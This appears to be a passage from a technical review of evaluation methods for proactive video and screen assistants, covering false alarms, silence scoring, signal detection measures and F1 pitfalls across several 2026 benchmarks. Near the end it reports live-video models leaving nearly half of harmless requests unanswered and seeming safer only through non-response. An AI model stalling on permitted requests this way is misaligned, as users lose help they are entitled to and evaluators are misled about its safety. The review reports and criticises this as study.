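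The polling adapter causes some of the repetition. It instructs the model not to repeat earlier reports, but starts each poll from a fresh prompt that omits the model's earlier replies. When the team kept those replies in the conversation, silence compliance rose for all six open models they tried this with. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 10.9 to 25.6, still far below the volunteers' score, so the missing replies explain only part of the problem. Gemma-3n's score rose from 11.9 to 54.7, but its timing accuracy fell from 81.9 to 31.0.

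The agents, which can use tools to inspect individual frames before they decide, come closest to the volunteers. But the logged Claude agents take about half a minute per decision, and the benchmark stops the video while they think. When the team replayed one Claude Sonnet 5 agent's decisions at their real speed, its timing accuracy fell from 66.5 to 0.3, while its silence compliance rose to 91.8 because it rarely had a chance to speak.

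### Silent streams and near misses

The formula for silence compliance divides by the number of events, so it doesn't work on a negative stream, which has none. Word error rate has the same problem on audio without speech. Song and colleagues give a negative stream 100 points if the system outputs nothing and zero if it outputs anything. This is stricter than the noise score in PIRA-Bench, which drops 41 points for the first invented task.

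They also tried two milder rules. One gives a stream with M false positives 100 / (1 + M) points. The other charges five seconds of the stream for each false positive, so a two-minute stream loses about four points per alarm. Applied to systems A and B above, the rules give these average scores:

| Rule for a silent clip | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One false positive forfeits everything | 90 | 40 |
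| 100 / (1 + M) | 90.8 | 70 |
| Five seconds per false positive | 95 | 97.5 |

B wins only under the last rule, which is close to counting per minute. In the benchmark, switching to either of the milder rules barely changed the overall ranking of 30 configurations. But negative streams make up only 6.5% of the items, so they have little effect on the overall score under any rule. In a test with many more negative streams, the choice of rule could easily determine the winner.

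JoyAI-VL spoke on 62 of the 69 negative streams (89.9%). Its controller is supposed to determine when it stays silent, but seems to help only a little. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11.0 on silence compliance with the controller and 5.9 with ordinary polling on the same items.

A low false-positive rate on these streams isn't necessarily a good sign. Given only the instruction and no video, Qwen3-VL-8B spoke on one of the 69 streams, even though nothing in its input showed that the event was absent.

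The near-miss test is meant to detect this. Each of its 53 suites combines a counting task with near misses from the same video, 106 in total. To pass a suite, a system has to respond to at least one real event soon enough to earn some credit, and say nothing within five seconds of any near miss. The model without video failed every suite. The best open system, LLaVA-OV2, passed 26.4%, and JoyAI-VL passed 22.6%.

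One of the scripted policies, which speaks in bursts without looking at the video, also passed 22.6%. A system can pass by luck if it catches one event and happens to be quiet around the near misses, and it doesn't have to get the count right. So JoyAI-VL's result isn't evidence that it can tell a near miss from a real event. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents did much better, passing 60.4% and 54.7%, but they had the whole video in advance.

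### Would it help to say less?

To test a crude way of making talkative systems talk less, Song and colleagues deleted recorded replies at random, down to a tenth of the original number. In all four systems they tried, silence compliance rose but timing accuracy fell, because the deletions removed useful replies as well as useless ones. Any method for improving restraint should do better than random deletion.

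Changing the response threshold built into VideoLLM-online raised its timing accuracy from 30.2 to 51.7 but lowered its silence compliance from 56.4 to 18.4.

The team then used the answer key to delete only the violations and the replies on negative streams. Timing accuracy stayed the same, and silence compliance necessarily rose to 100. On the items they used, the overall score rose from 33.9 to 66.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 38.4 to 63.9 for JoyAI-VL. A system in use has no answer key, but the result shows that the models were already producing many well-timed replies among thousands of others (the filter deleted 3,418 of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies). The models mainly need a better way to choose which replies to keep.

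### Unwanted responses per minute

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) counts false positives by time as well as by clip. Its benchmark has 400 videos of everyday situations, with instructions such as to warn a user with a white cane about obstacles or to watch a baby and raise the alarm if it falls. In 290 of the videos the assistant has to intervene at least once, 555 times in total. In the other 110 it should stay silent throughout.

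Some of the silent videos show the same scenes as the ones that need help, except that somebody deals with the hazard. The team generated videos with AI to make these pairs, which accounts for 93 of the 110 silent clips. The other 17 are real recordings, so the results are better evidence about staged scenes than about hours of ordinary life.

Silence success is the share of the 110 silent clips in which the system produced no output. The rate of unwanted responses is the number of responses that begin during any period of required silence, including quiet stretches in the other 290 videos, divided by the total length of those periods in minutes. An intervention counts towards recall only if it is on time and has the right content.

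| System | Recall | Silence success | Unwanted responses per minute | Crashed sessions (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 62.3% | 91.8% | – | – |
| JoyAI-VL | 20.0% | 0.0% | – | 0 |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 82.7% | 1.41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 4.1% | 80.9% | 1.34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 93.6% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Venus-Omni | 2.0% | 77.3% | 0.48 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 1.4% | 95.5% | 0.14 | 0 |
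| Gander | 1.1% | 99.1% | – | 0 |

Gander, MiniCPM-o and Gemini responded less often than people on the silent clips, but they missed more than 96% of the occasions when somebody needed help. Slowness explains little of these misses, since allowing an extra ten seconds for each response raised recall by at most six percentage points for any system.

In the table, MOSS-VL and Venus-Omni are a real example of the reversal between systems A and B. MOSS-VL spoke in 19 of the silent clips and Venus-Omni in 25, but MOSS-VL made almost three times as many unwanted responses per minute. It may talk more once it has started, or it may talk more in the quiet parts of videos that do need help, which only the rate per minute includes. The published totals don't separate these explanations.

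A clearer example comes from an experiment in which the user spoke the instruction before the video instead of writing it. Qwen3.5 Flash responded at least once in all 110 silent clips, while MOSS-VL stayed silent in 16.4% of them. But Qwen3.5 Flash made fewer unwanted responses per minute, 3.44 compared with 4.64. Most of its unwanted responses came in the first two seconds. In one video, it said that it was watching and asked which basketball rule the user wanted to know. Many users would find this harmless or even reassuring, but it lowers the silence score as much as a false report that a child has fallen.

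### Crashes and stray output

A system that crashes at the start of a video produces no false positives, so counting outputs alone would make the crash look like a perfect result. Hong and colleagues therefore record crashed sessions separately and do not count their lack of output as correct.

Qwen3.5 Flash earned no credit on 21 of the 110 silent clips, but 31 of its 400 sessions crashed, so some of those 21 may be crashes rather than false positives. Its false-positive rate could be well below the 19% that the table seems to imply.

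The rate per minute, by contrast, looks better when a session crashes, because the denominator still includes that session's quiet minutes. With spoken instructions, Venus-Omni's rate fell from 0.48 to 0.38 while its crashes rose from 0 to 30, so the crashes may account for part of the improvement.

Some output is also hard to classify as speech. AURA, another system in the study, stayed silent in only 0.9% of the silent clips, but in 385 of its 400 sessions it produced unusable text, typically a bare timestamp such as "<2.5 seconds>". The team counts any non-empty output as a break in silence, though it isn't clear whether a user would have heard these strings. A tester who gets such strings, or a lone full stop from Whisper, has to decide whether to measure what the model produces or what reaches the user.

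### Reminding the assistant of its task

Low recall might mean that a model loses track of its instructions as the video goes on. Hong and colleagues tested five systems with periodic text reminders. Two versions repeated the full task, either every second or every five seconds. A third told the model every second to continue the original task and stay silent unless its condition was met. Each cell gives recall, followed by unwanted responses per minute:

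| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Live | Venus-Omni | MOSS-VL | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4%; 0.57 | 2.0%; 0.48 | 5.8%; 1.41 | 1.4%; 0.14 | 4.1%; 1.34 |
| Full task, every 5 seconds | 20.5%; 5.16 | 10.3%; 7.58 | 14.1%; 4.48 | 1.8%; 0.20 | 3.4%; 1.29 |
| Full task, every second | 12.4%; 4.96 | 13.5%; 21.68 | 6.9%; 5.13 | 5.4%; 0.64 | 3.4%; 1.29 |
| General, every second | 11.7%; 4.06 | 6.7%; 10.72 | 3.8%; 1.73 | 2.9%; 0.43 | 3.2%; 1.25 |

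Gemini's recall rose the most, by 17.12 percentage points with a reminder every five seconds, but it also gave about 4.6 more unwanted responses per minute. These came about once every 105 seconds without reminders and about once every 12 seconds with them. Few people would keep an assistant like that switched on, particularly since it still missed almost four in five required interventions.

The general reminder told the models to stay silent unless the condition was met, yet it raised Gemini's unwanted responses from 0.57 to 4.06 per minute and made both numbers worse for MOSS-VL. This suggests that the models often treat a new message as a cue to respond, regardless of its content. The content matters too, since recall was higher for every system when the reminder each second contained the full task (though for Qwen3.5 Flash the difference was a single intervention).

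So reminders are a poor test of whether the models had forgotten their task. A fairer test would put the instructions somewhere the model can always access them, without sending a new message each time. Hong and colleagues propose something similar but haven't tested it.

### Questions about events that never happen

*StreamOV* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a smaller test, SOVBench-T, with one decision per item. In 120 items, the information the user asks about eventually appears in the video or its soundtrack, and in the other 106 it never does. A system should respond in the first group and wait throughout the second.

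The team tested ROMA and its own system, StreamOV. ROMA responded to 59.2% of the positive items and 55.7% of the negative ones, so whether it responded depended very little on whether the information was there. StreamOV responded to 98.3% of the positive items and 17.9% of the negative ones. It leaves the underlying language model unchanged and adds a small trigger network, which uses the model's internal state before any text is written to determine whether to respond or wait.

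The comparison favours StreamOV because Xie and colleagues trained the trigger on videos from the same collection as the test. They used about 5,000 examples, half of them negative. For each negative example, they took a question about one moment and cut the video off before the answer appeared. They also threw out unclear cases, such as questions about a topic that runs through the whole video. This gives cleaner labels but probably removes many near misses.

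Another StreamOV result shows how a single score can hide an increase in false positives. With the trigger but without StreamOV's method for choosing what to keep in memory, the system responded to 76.7% of positive items and 13.2% of negative ones. Adding that method raised the F1 score from 81.4% to 90.5%, but it also raised the number of false positives from 14 to 19.

### When an early warning counts as silence

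*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents P3IBench, a benchmark of 533 tasks. Every second, the model either replies or outputs a fixed word or token that means it has nothing to say. The tasks include warning of a car crash before it happens and reporting when an object disappears from view.

Each target response gets the score of the best reply assigned to it, divided by the number of replies assigned to it. A correct warning that the model gives three times scores a third as much as one it gives once. On the crash warnings, this penalty for repetition lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 71.4 to 21.3.

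The score has two versions, which treat early replies differently. In one, a reply before the first target scores zero. In the other, it can match the nearest target, with a deduction that grows with the gap, so a reply ten seconds early keeps about 61% of its value. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on crash warnings and other tasks. After the first stage of training, its crash-warning score rose from 41.8 to 61.8 when early replies could match, but fell from 30.9 to 3.0 when they couldn't. The model had learned to give warnings, but nearly always before the moment the annotators had marked. A warning a few seconds early may be the best kind for a driver, or it may be a false positive that happened to come before a crash. We can't tell which from a test where every video ends in danger.

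This matters for one of the paper's main conclusions, that models built for live video are too silent. JoyAI-VL made no reply in 79% of the target windows for crash warnings, but it spoke on 62 of 69 negative streams in *InteractionBench* and on every silent clip in *Omni-Life*. In many of the windows where it seemed silent, it had probably replied too early, since its crash-warning score rises from 19.7 to 50.6 when early replies can count as matches.

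MMDuet2, another model built for live video, never replied in P3IBench's crash-warning windows and scored zero in both versions, so early speech can't explain its results. In *InteractionBench*, it averaged 7.5 premature replies per event. The two benchmarks used different prompts and frame settings, and either could have changed how readily it spoke. It also never replied in the windows for P3IBench's object task, but it scored exactly 26 at every frame rate tested. This is probably because the object never disappears in about a quarter of those videos, so a model that says nothing gets them right.

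## Ability to detect and readiness to respond

A model may raise a false alarm because it can't tell a quiet scene from a real event, or because it can but responds to very weak evidence anyway. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes the same distinction for hallucination in general. Similarly, a model may miss an event because it fails to notice it, or because it notices but stays silent. These causes need different remedies. If a model can't tell simmering from boiling, making it more cautious will reduce its false positives but increase its misses.

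Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides a separate measure for each of these.

### Evidence, thresholds and d-prime

The theory assumes that every input gives the observer some amount of evidence, measured as a single number, and that the observer responds if the number is above a threshold. The evidence varies even among inputs of the same kind, so some simmering pots look closer to boiling than some pots that are boiling.

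In an example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), the evidence averages 0 for negative inputs and 2 for positive inputs. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the observer responds to 93.3% of the positive inputs and 30.9% of the negative ones. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would reduce the false-positive rate to 6.7%, but it would also reduce the hit rate (recall) to 69.1%. The observer can get more hits and fewer false positives at the same time only if the two distributions overlap less.

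Two formulas recover the separation and the threshold from the observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d-prime (d′), is the distance between the two averages. The second, the criterion c, is the distance of the threshold from their midpoint. A negative c means the observer leans towards responding. In the example, d′ is 2 at both thresholds, while c moves from −0.5 to 0.5.

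A d′ of 0 means the observer can't tell the two kinds of input apart. According to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a d′ of 1 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 69%, and a d′ of 2 to about 84%. These figures assume a neutral threshold.

A comparison in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) shows why it helps to measure both d′ and c. On a yes/no task about videos, Qwen2.5-72B had a hit rate of 57% and a false-positive rate of 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 83% and 67%. Both models have a d′ of 0.51, so they are about equally able to tell real cases from false ones. Gemini's rates are higher because it is more ready to answer yes, with a c of −0.70 compared with 0.08 for Qwen.

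The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. A cautious observer falls near the bottom left of the curve, and one who readily reports a detection falls near the top right. Better discriminability moves the curve towards the top left. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

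If the two distributions aren't normal or have different spreads, d′ changes with the threshold, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to detect this. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) ran 168,000 trials of factual questions on three language models and found unequal spreads in all of them. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite, so researchers usually add a small correction to the counts. Near those extremes, d′ can be misleading. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), hit rates were so close to 100% that a high d′ showed only that a model rarely said yes to negative inputs.

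### Warning of accidents in PaSBench-Video

*PaSBench-Video*, which Zhao and colleagues released in June 2026, tests whether a model can warn of an accident before it happens. It has 481 risk videos, each ending in an accident, and 259 safe videos, whose screening is described above. The risk videos show driving (201), daily life (201), industrial work (46) and healthcare (33). The safe videos show ordinary driving (105) and ordinary scenes from home and surveillance cameras (154).

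Every 0.3 seconds, the model gets the last three seconds of video and its own summary of what came before, and decides whether to warn. The summary leaves out the model's earlier decisions to warn, which probably encourages repetition. For each risk video, annotators marked when the danger first becomes visible and when the accident begins. Four hit rates, each stricter than the last, use these times:

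| Measure | What the model must do | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-Det | Warn at least one second before the accident | 80.2% | 93.6% |
| Any-Hit | Give such a warning after the danger becomes visible | 74.6% | 81.1% |
| First-Hit | Give its first warning in that window | 28.1% | 30.8% |
| First-Act | Also name the right danger in that first warning | 14.3% | 20.0% |

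Gemini scored 20.0% on the strictest measure, the best of the 13 models. It may have had a small advantage, because the team kept only videos in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and another model had both judged the danger foreseeable.

Scores drop sharply at First-Hit because the models usually warn in the right window but have often already warned before it. In driving videos, the first warning came before the danger was visible 90% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of those early warnings may have been reasonable, since annotators chose the later moment when they weren't sure. On average, more than 40% of well-timed first warnings named the wrong danger, such as a turquoise bus when a brown sedan was pulling into the lane.

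Claude Opus 4.7 also warned in 46.7% of the safe videos. Using Any-Det as the hit rate gives:

d′ = z(80.2%) − z(46.7%) = 0.85 + 0.08 = 0.93

c = −½ (0.85 − 0.08) = −0.38

On these figures, the model is moderately able to tell dangerous videos from safe ones and leans towards warning. But the figures are only illustrative, because the risk videos include AI-generated scenes and collections of mishaps and the safe ones include neither, so a model might tell them apart by style.

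The safe videos are also longer, with a median of 35.4 seconds compared with 14.9 for the unsafe ones. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) proves that when a single warning is enough to flag a video, watching for longer can only raise the false-positive rate. The formulas assume one decision per clip, but Claude Opus 4.7 made many. It gave an average of 38.9 warnings per safe driving clip, or about one in every three decisions.

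### Do the models differ only in their thresholds?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models behave like a system with a single sensitivity knob. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models with a higher First-Act rate also tend to have a higher false-positive rate. The correlation across the 13 models is 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.
2. No model combines a high hit rate with a low false-positive rate.
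3. Models that warn more often don't time their first warnings better. The share of videos with a well-timed first warning stays between 9% and 31%, and the extra warnings mostly come too early.
4. Models do much worse in driving, where routine and dangerous scenes look alike.
5. So the models respond to activity in the scene without working out whether it will lead to harm, and turning up their sensitivity produces more warnings but not better ones.

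The correlation is weak support for this. With only 13 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.88. The correlation also compares different models, whereas a response threshold would be adjusted within a single model. First-Act is also the wrong hit rate for detecting such a threshold. A model with an extremely low threshold would warn in the first second of every video, usually before any danger was visible, so its false-positive rate would be 100% and its First-Act rate close to zero. Lowering the threshold from a high value should therefore make First-Act rise and then fall.

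A better check is to compare d′ between models. If they differed only in their thresholds, they would all have about the same d′. The published results by domain and by source give these totals for six of the models:

| Model | Any-Det | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.6% | 82.6% | 0.58 | −1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.2% | 46.7% | 0.93 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 71.0% | −0.14 | −0.48 |
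| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.6% | 52.5% | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 30.5% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 12.0% | 0.22 | 1.06 |

The models differ a lot in d′ as well as in threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5-27B have similar false-positive rates, yet Claude warned in 80% of the risk videos and Qwen in 52%. The absolute values of d′ are unreliable for the reasons above, and the negative ones probably come from the extra length of the safe clips. But every model was tested on the same videos, so the differences between models are more reliable.

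The second premise is true of the benchmark as a whole but less so of daily life, where Claude Opus 4.7 had a First-Hit rate of 56.2% on home and surveillance videos and a false-positive rate of 22.7%. The third premise is well supported and doesn't depend on the correlation.

Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same Any-Det rate in daily life and driving, about 84% to 85%, but it warned in 22.7% of the safe daily-life clips and 81.9% of the safe driving clips. That gives a d′ of about 1.7 in daily life and 0.1 in driving. If the model's threshold for warning was the same in both, real dangers produced about as much evidence in each, and ordinary traffic produced almost as much as real danger. A person walking around a house at 2:30 a.m. is unusual in itself, while a car merging into a lane is dangerous only if the gap is too small.

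This result supports the view that the models can't distinguish danger from ordinary traffic. However, it concerns discriminability and doesn't show that a single factor accounts for the differences between models.

A direct test would take fairly little work. The models had to return a risk level, from "none" to "critical", and a confidence value with every decision. A researcher could count only the warnings above a chosen level, then vary that level to get an ROC curve for each model without running it again.

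### Moving the threshold within one model

*ReWorld-Track* (2026) reports such a sweep for a system that follows a target from one camera to another and accepts a match when its score passes a threshold:

| Threshold | Correct matches accepted | False matches accepted | Average delay | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.72 s | 2.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 83.6% | 4.9% | 1.03 s | 2.63 | 0.34 |
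| 0.95 | 76.9% | 2.5% | 1.52 s | 2.70 | 0.61 |

As expected, both rates fall as the threshold rises, but d′ isn't constant. The distributions may not have the shape the formulas assume, or the system may get better evidence when it waits longer, since in video the threshold partly determines how much an observer sees before it responds.

For a model that talks, the threshold can change the evidence in another way. In *Proact-VL*, Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to comment on computer games. Every second, a small network estimates the probability that the model should speak, and the model speaks if that probability reaches the threshold. The team plotted the probability over five minutes of one game at three thresholds. At 0.1, the model talked almost continuously and the probability swung widely. At 0.5, it alternated between speech and silence. At 1.0, it never spoke,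 and the curve was smooth and slightly higher during periods when a human commentator had spoken.

The curve differs across the three plots because Proact-VL's comments become part of its input, so earlier comments can lead it to produce more. In the standard theory, all three plots would show the same curve, with only the threshold at a different height. A researcher therefore can't work out how Proact-VL would behave at a high threshold by discarding some of its comments from a low one, and has to run the model on the video again at each threshold.

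Yan and colleagues also ran their full benchmark at a range of thresholds. In all three kinds of task, F1 fell as the threshold rose. These results don't give an ROC curve, since F1 combines hits and false positives in one score and favours settings that make the model speak more when speaking is often correct. Commentary quality, measured as a win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, was best at higher thresholds: about 0.5 for guidance, 0.6 for a single commentator and 0.9 for commentary with a partner.

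Many models don't have an explicit threshold, but a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average, and every shift was towards answering "AI". d′ changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons c didn't move, because the model gave the same answer to almost every text whatever the stated share.

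The same reasoning applies to the noise frames in PIRA-Bench, which Chai and colleagues think make strong models lower their thresholds. A lower threshold should raise recall, and recall did rise with noise for three of the four models. But GPT-5.2's rose by only one percentage point, even though it had been missing about 16% of the tasks. Idle screenshots give a model more chances to make mistakes. They also push relevant screenshots out of the framework's short memory, which could leave the model with less relevant information.

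A researcher could separate these explanations by counting only the false proposals that a model makes on the relevant screenshots, with and without noise elsewhere in the recording. If the threshold had dropped, both these false proposals and recall should increase when noise is present. If the extra mistakes all came from the idle screens, the simpler explanation would be that the model had more chances to make them.

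### Better detection or just more answers

An intervention improves discriminability if it reduces false positives without losing hits, or adds hits without adding false positives. When both rates move in the same direction, d′ helps show whether anything changed besides the threshold.

POPE, the yes/no test of objects in photographs, has equal numbers of present and absent objects. This makes it possible to work out both rates from accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, or from precision and recall. Two decoding methods, which change how a model chooses its words without retraining it, give quite different results:

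| Method and photographs | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, COCO | 87.1% → 88.6% | 76.3% → 85.0% | 2.1% → 7.8% | 2.75 → 2.46 | 0.66 → 0.19 |
| Contrastive decoding, GQA | 80.9% → 78.0% | 84.9% → 91.3% | 23.1% → 35.3% | 1.77 → 1.74 | −0.15 → −0.49 |
| Ensemble decoding, COCO | 83.3% → 89.6% | 72.8% → 82.0% | 6.2% → 2.8% | 2.14 → 2.82 | 0.46 → 0.49 |

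The first two rows come from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025). Visual contrastive decoding lowers the scores of words that the model also favours when the image is distorted. It is meant to reduce hallucination, but it made the model answer "yes" more often. On the COCO photographs, where the model had answered "no" too often, accuracy rose even though the false-positive rate more than tripled. On the harder GQA questions, where the model already leaned towards "yes", the same shift reduced accuracy. Neither result shows any improvement in discriminability.

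Ensemble decoding, from *Do You Keep an Eye on What I Ask?* (2025), raised hits and lowered false positives with little change in c, but the baseline may explain much of this apparent improvement. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* warns that some methods look good only because they effectively replace random sampling with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable word. The baseline for ensemble decoding varied from run to run, which suggests it used random sampling. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, greedy decoding had a d′ of 2.75 on the same type of question, close to the 2.82 for ensemble decoding. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different models or settings.

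Training can improve both precision and recall. In an experiment with Proact-VL at a fixed threshold of 0.5, Yan and colleagues tested two training objectives separately and together. The first rewards the model for correctly deciding each second whether to speak. The second penalises sudden jumps in the speaking probability and keeps its average close to how much a human speaks. With only the first objective, precision was 12% and recall 14%. Adding the second raised them to 66% and 62%. Because both rose, the improvement can't be just the effect of a lower threshold. With only the second objective, precision was 45% and recall 67%. Recall was therefore slightly higher than with both objectives, although Yan and colleagues say that removing either one reduces both precision and recall.

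Calm-Whisper improved Whisper's ability to tell speech from non-speech, because it removed most of the invented text with almost no increase in word errors. By contrast, deleting a video assistant's replies at random also removes useful ones. Reminders raised Gemini's recall in live video but also made it interrupt about nine times as often.

When two systems have different thresholds, the fairest comparison is at the same number of false alarms. *costream* (2025) makes a similar comparison of wearable fall detectors. At settings where two detectors found 88% and 89% of falls, one raised 3.60 false alarms per hour and the other 1.68.

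### Models that hardly ever answer

Reducing false positives can make a model respond too rarely. *Streaming Tax* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2026) compared six models built for live video with the ordinary video models they were trained from. In one test, each live model received a video and then a multiple-choice question about it. MMDuet, which has a separate component for deciding when to reply, answered only 0.8% of the questions correctly because it almost never replied. When the team forced it to answer from the same memory, its accuracy rose to 66.0%. It scored 65.6% when it processed the video in the ordinary way, so almost all of its loss in the live format came from failing to reply.

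MMDuet rarely responded to other kinds of question either. It answered one of 2,000 requests in a fairness test and none of 600 questions about where a video had been filmed. Its F1 on the gaming benchmark of Yan and colleagues was 0.18%, as one would expect from a model that rarely responds.

The experiment shows that MMDuet had the information it needed to answer, but not that it can decide when to speak, because every item contained a direct question with an answer. Forcing a reply is equivalent to setting the response threshold to zero. That is fine when a user has just asked a question, but in a video with nothing to report it would produce a false positive at every opportunity. To measure d′ for MMDuet's decisions, a tester would also need videos of this kind, and would have to vary the threshold both on them and on videos with something to report.

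Other models in the study stayed silent because of their prompts. Removing the system prompt for live video eliminated silent replies from MMDuet2 on the fairness questions tested. It also reduced the share of harmful requests that AURA put off answering from 62% to 2%. AURA's parent model didn't put off answering when given the same prompt, so AURA must have acquired this behaviour in training. Yang and colleagues suspect that the training data for live models contains far more silent moments than replies, but they haven't tested this. The Proact-VL team had a similar concern and used a separate speaking probability, partly because training a model to write a "silence" token over and over can make it collapse into one behaviour.

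Some wrong answers after a live video come from lost evidence rather than the model's threshold for responding. AURA discards older frames to save memory. When it kept all of them, its accuracy came within 0.3 percentage points of its score in ordinary processing. Lowering its threshold would only have produced more guesses, because it had already discarded the evidence.

Models can also appear safer because they fail to respond. On harmful requests about videos, the average share of successful attacks was 33 percentage points lower in live mode than in ordinary mode, mostly because the models left requests unanswered. Five of the six models refused or safely redirected no more harmful requests than in ordinary mode. The models also left an average of 47.2% of harmless requests unanswered. The team's remedy, Stream++, forces a final answer but adds a separate check for harmful requests. With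 it, the models refused only 4.8% of harmless requests.

Both failures can occur in the same test. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests whether models notify the user at the right moments in first-person video. Recall reached 79.5%, but precision was nearly always below 10%. In a harder version, where models have to start, maintain and stop a tool in the background, JoyAI-VL had the highest precision, 22.2%, but detected only 0.7% of the events. The same model responded during most of the negative streams in *InteractionBench*, so it makes little sense to describe a model as likely or unlikely to respond without naming the task and the prompt.

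Some silence is unavoidable if a system has many chances to respond when it shouldn't. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) works this out for assistants that search a large store of memories for something worth mentioning. As the number of irrelevant memories grows, the false-positive rate for each one has to fall. This forces the system towards the bottom left of its ROC curve, where it also misses most of the relevant memories.

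The same applies to seconds of video. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 and its developer accepts a false positive in 5% of quiet clips. If the model makes one decision per clip, it can catch 64% of real events. If it makes 120 independent decisions, one per second, the false-positive rate for each has to be about 0.04%, and the model catches only 9% of events that are visible for one second. It would catch about 61% of events that stay visible for ten seconds if the evidence in each second were independent, but consecutive seconds of video look very similar, so the real figure would be lower.

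## Single scores that reward both detection and restraint

Recall and the false-positive rate together describe fairly well when a model responds, but ranking models requires a single number. F1 is a common choice, but it doesn't work for a single negative input, because the reference (the list of correct answers) is empty. Pooling all the inputs avoids this problem, but F1 then depends heavily on the base rate, the share of inputs that are positive.

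### F1 when the reference is empty

In terms of counts, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false positives + misses)

A negative input contains nothing to detect, so only false positives can enter the score. An assistant that proposes one unwanted task gets 0/1 and one that proposes ten gets 0/10, so both score zero. An assistant that correctly proposes nothing gets 0/0, which is undefined, so the tester has to choose a value. If the tester chooses zero, the correct response scores the same as proposing ten unwanted tasks. Choosing one instead gives full marks on every negative input to a program that never responds, and its average score equals the share of negative inputs in the test.

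Chai and colleagues avoid this in PIRA-Bench by calculating F1 only on positive recordings and scoring the negative ones separately. The alternative is to add up the hits, misses and false positives over the whole test and calculate F1 once. This pooled F1 is defined for any test with at least one positive input, but it depends on the base rate of positive inputs.

### An F1 of 81% for always making a suggestion

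A rule that always responds has 100% recall, and its precision equals the base rate p, the share of inputs that call for a response. Its pooled F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p). In the phone-assistant test from *PersonalAlign*, p is 68.3%, so always making a suggestion scores 81.1%.

These are results that Zhang and colleagues got on this test with Qwen3-VL-8B, with d′ calculated from the first two columns. ExpActivator is their program that stays silent when no routine has enough support:

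| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three latest records | 98.6% | 98% | 80.8% | 50% | 0.14 |
| HIM-Agent | 87.9% | 71% | 79.6% | 58% | 0.62 |
| ExpActivator | 79.5% | 36% | 81.0% | 72% | 1.18 |
| Always suggest | 100% | 100% | 81.1% | 50% | – |

Although the false-positive rate falls from 98% to 36%, the three methods have almost the same F1 because the loss of recall nearly cancels out the gain in precision. Balanced accuracy and d′ both improve greatly.

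The F1 scores are so close partly because 215 of the 315 situations are positive. If the proportions were reversed, with 100 positive situations and 215 negative ones, and each method kept its recall and false-positive rate, the F1 scores would be about 48%, 52% and 62%. Balanced accuracy and d′ would stay the same.

With another model, Qwen3.5-9B, F1 is higher for the method that interrupts almost constantly. Supplying the latest records gives an F1 of 80.4% with a false-positive rate of 90%, while ExpActivator gets an F1 of 72.8% with a false-positive rate of 21%. Balanced accuracy is higher for ExpActivator, at 71% compared with 53%.

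One problem with balanced accuracy is that it depends on the threshold as well as on discriminability. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues let ExpActivator count past records from any situation, such as those from home while the user was commuting. Balanced accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.6% and the false-positive rate rose from 37% to 62%, but the area under the ROC curve hardly changed (80.4% to 80.0%). With more records counting as support, the program reached its fixed threshold more often. A higher threshold would probably have recovered much of the loss.

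Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how good the suggestions are. With MAI-UI-8B, ExpActivator was far better than HIM-Agent at deciding when to speak (72.7% against 54.8%), but HIM-Agent's suggestions were slightly closer to what the user did (50.5% against 49.6% on a similarity score). A benchmark that also scores content needs a way to combine the two measures.

### Silent days

Designers of search evaluations faced the same problem a decade earlier. In 2015, TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, tested systems that monitored Twitter and notified users of tweets that matched their interests. On some days there was nothing relevant to send. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016) call these "silent days" in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems*.

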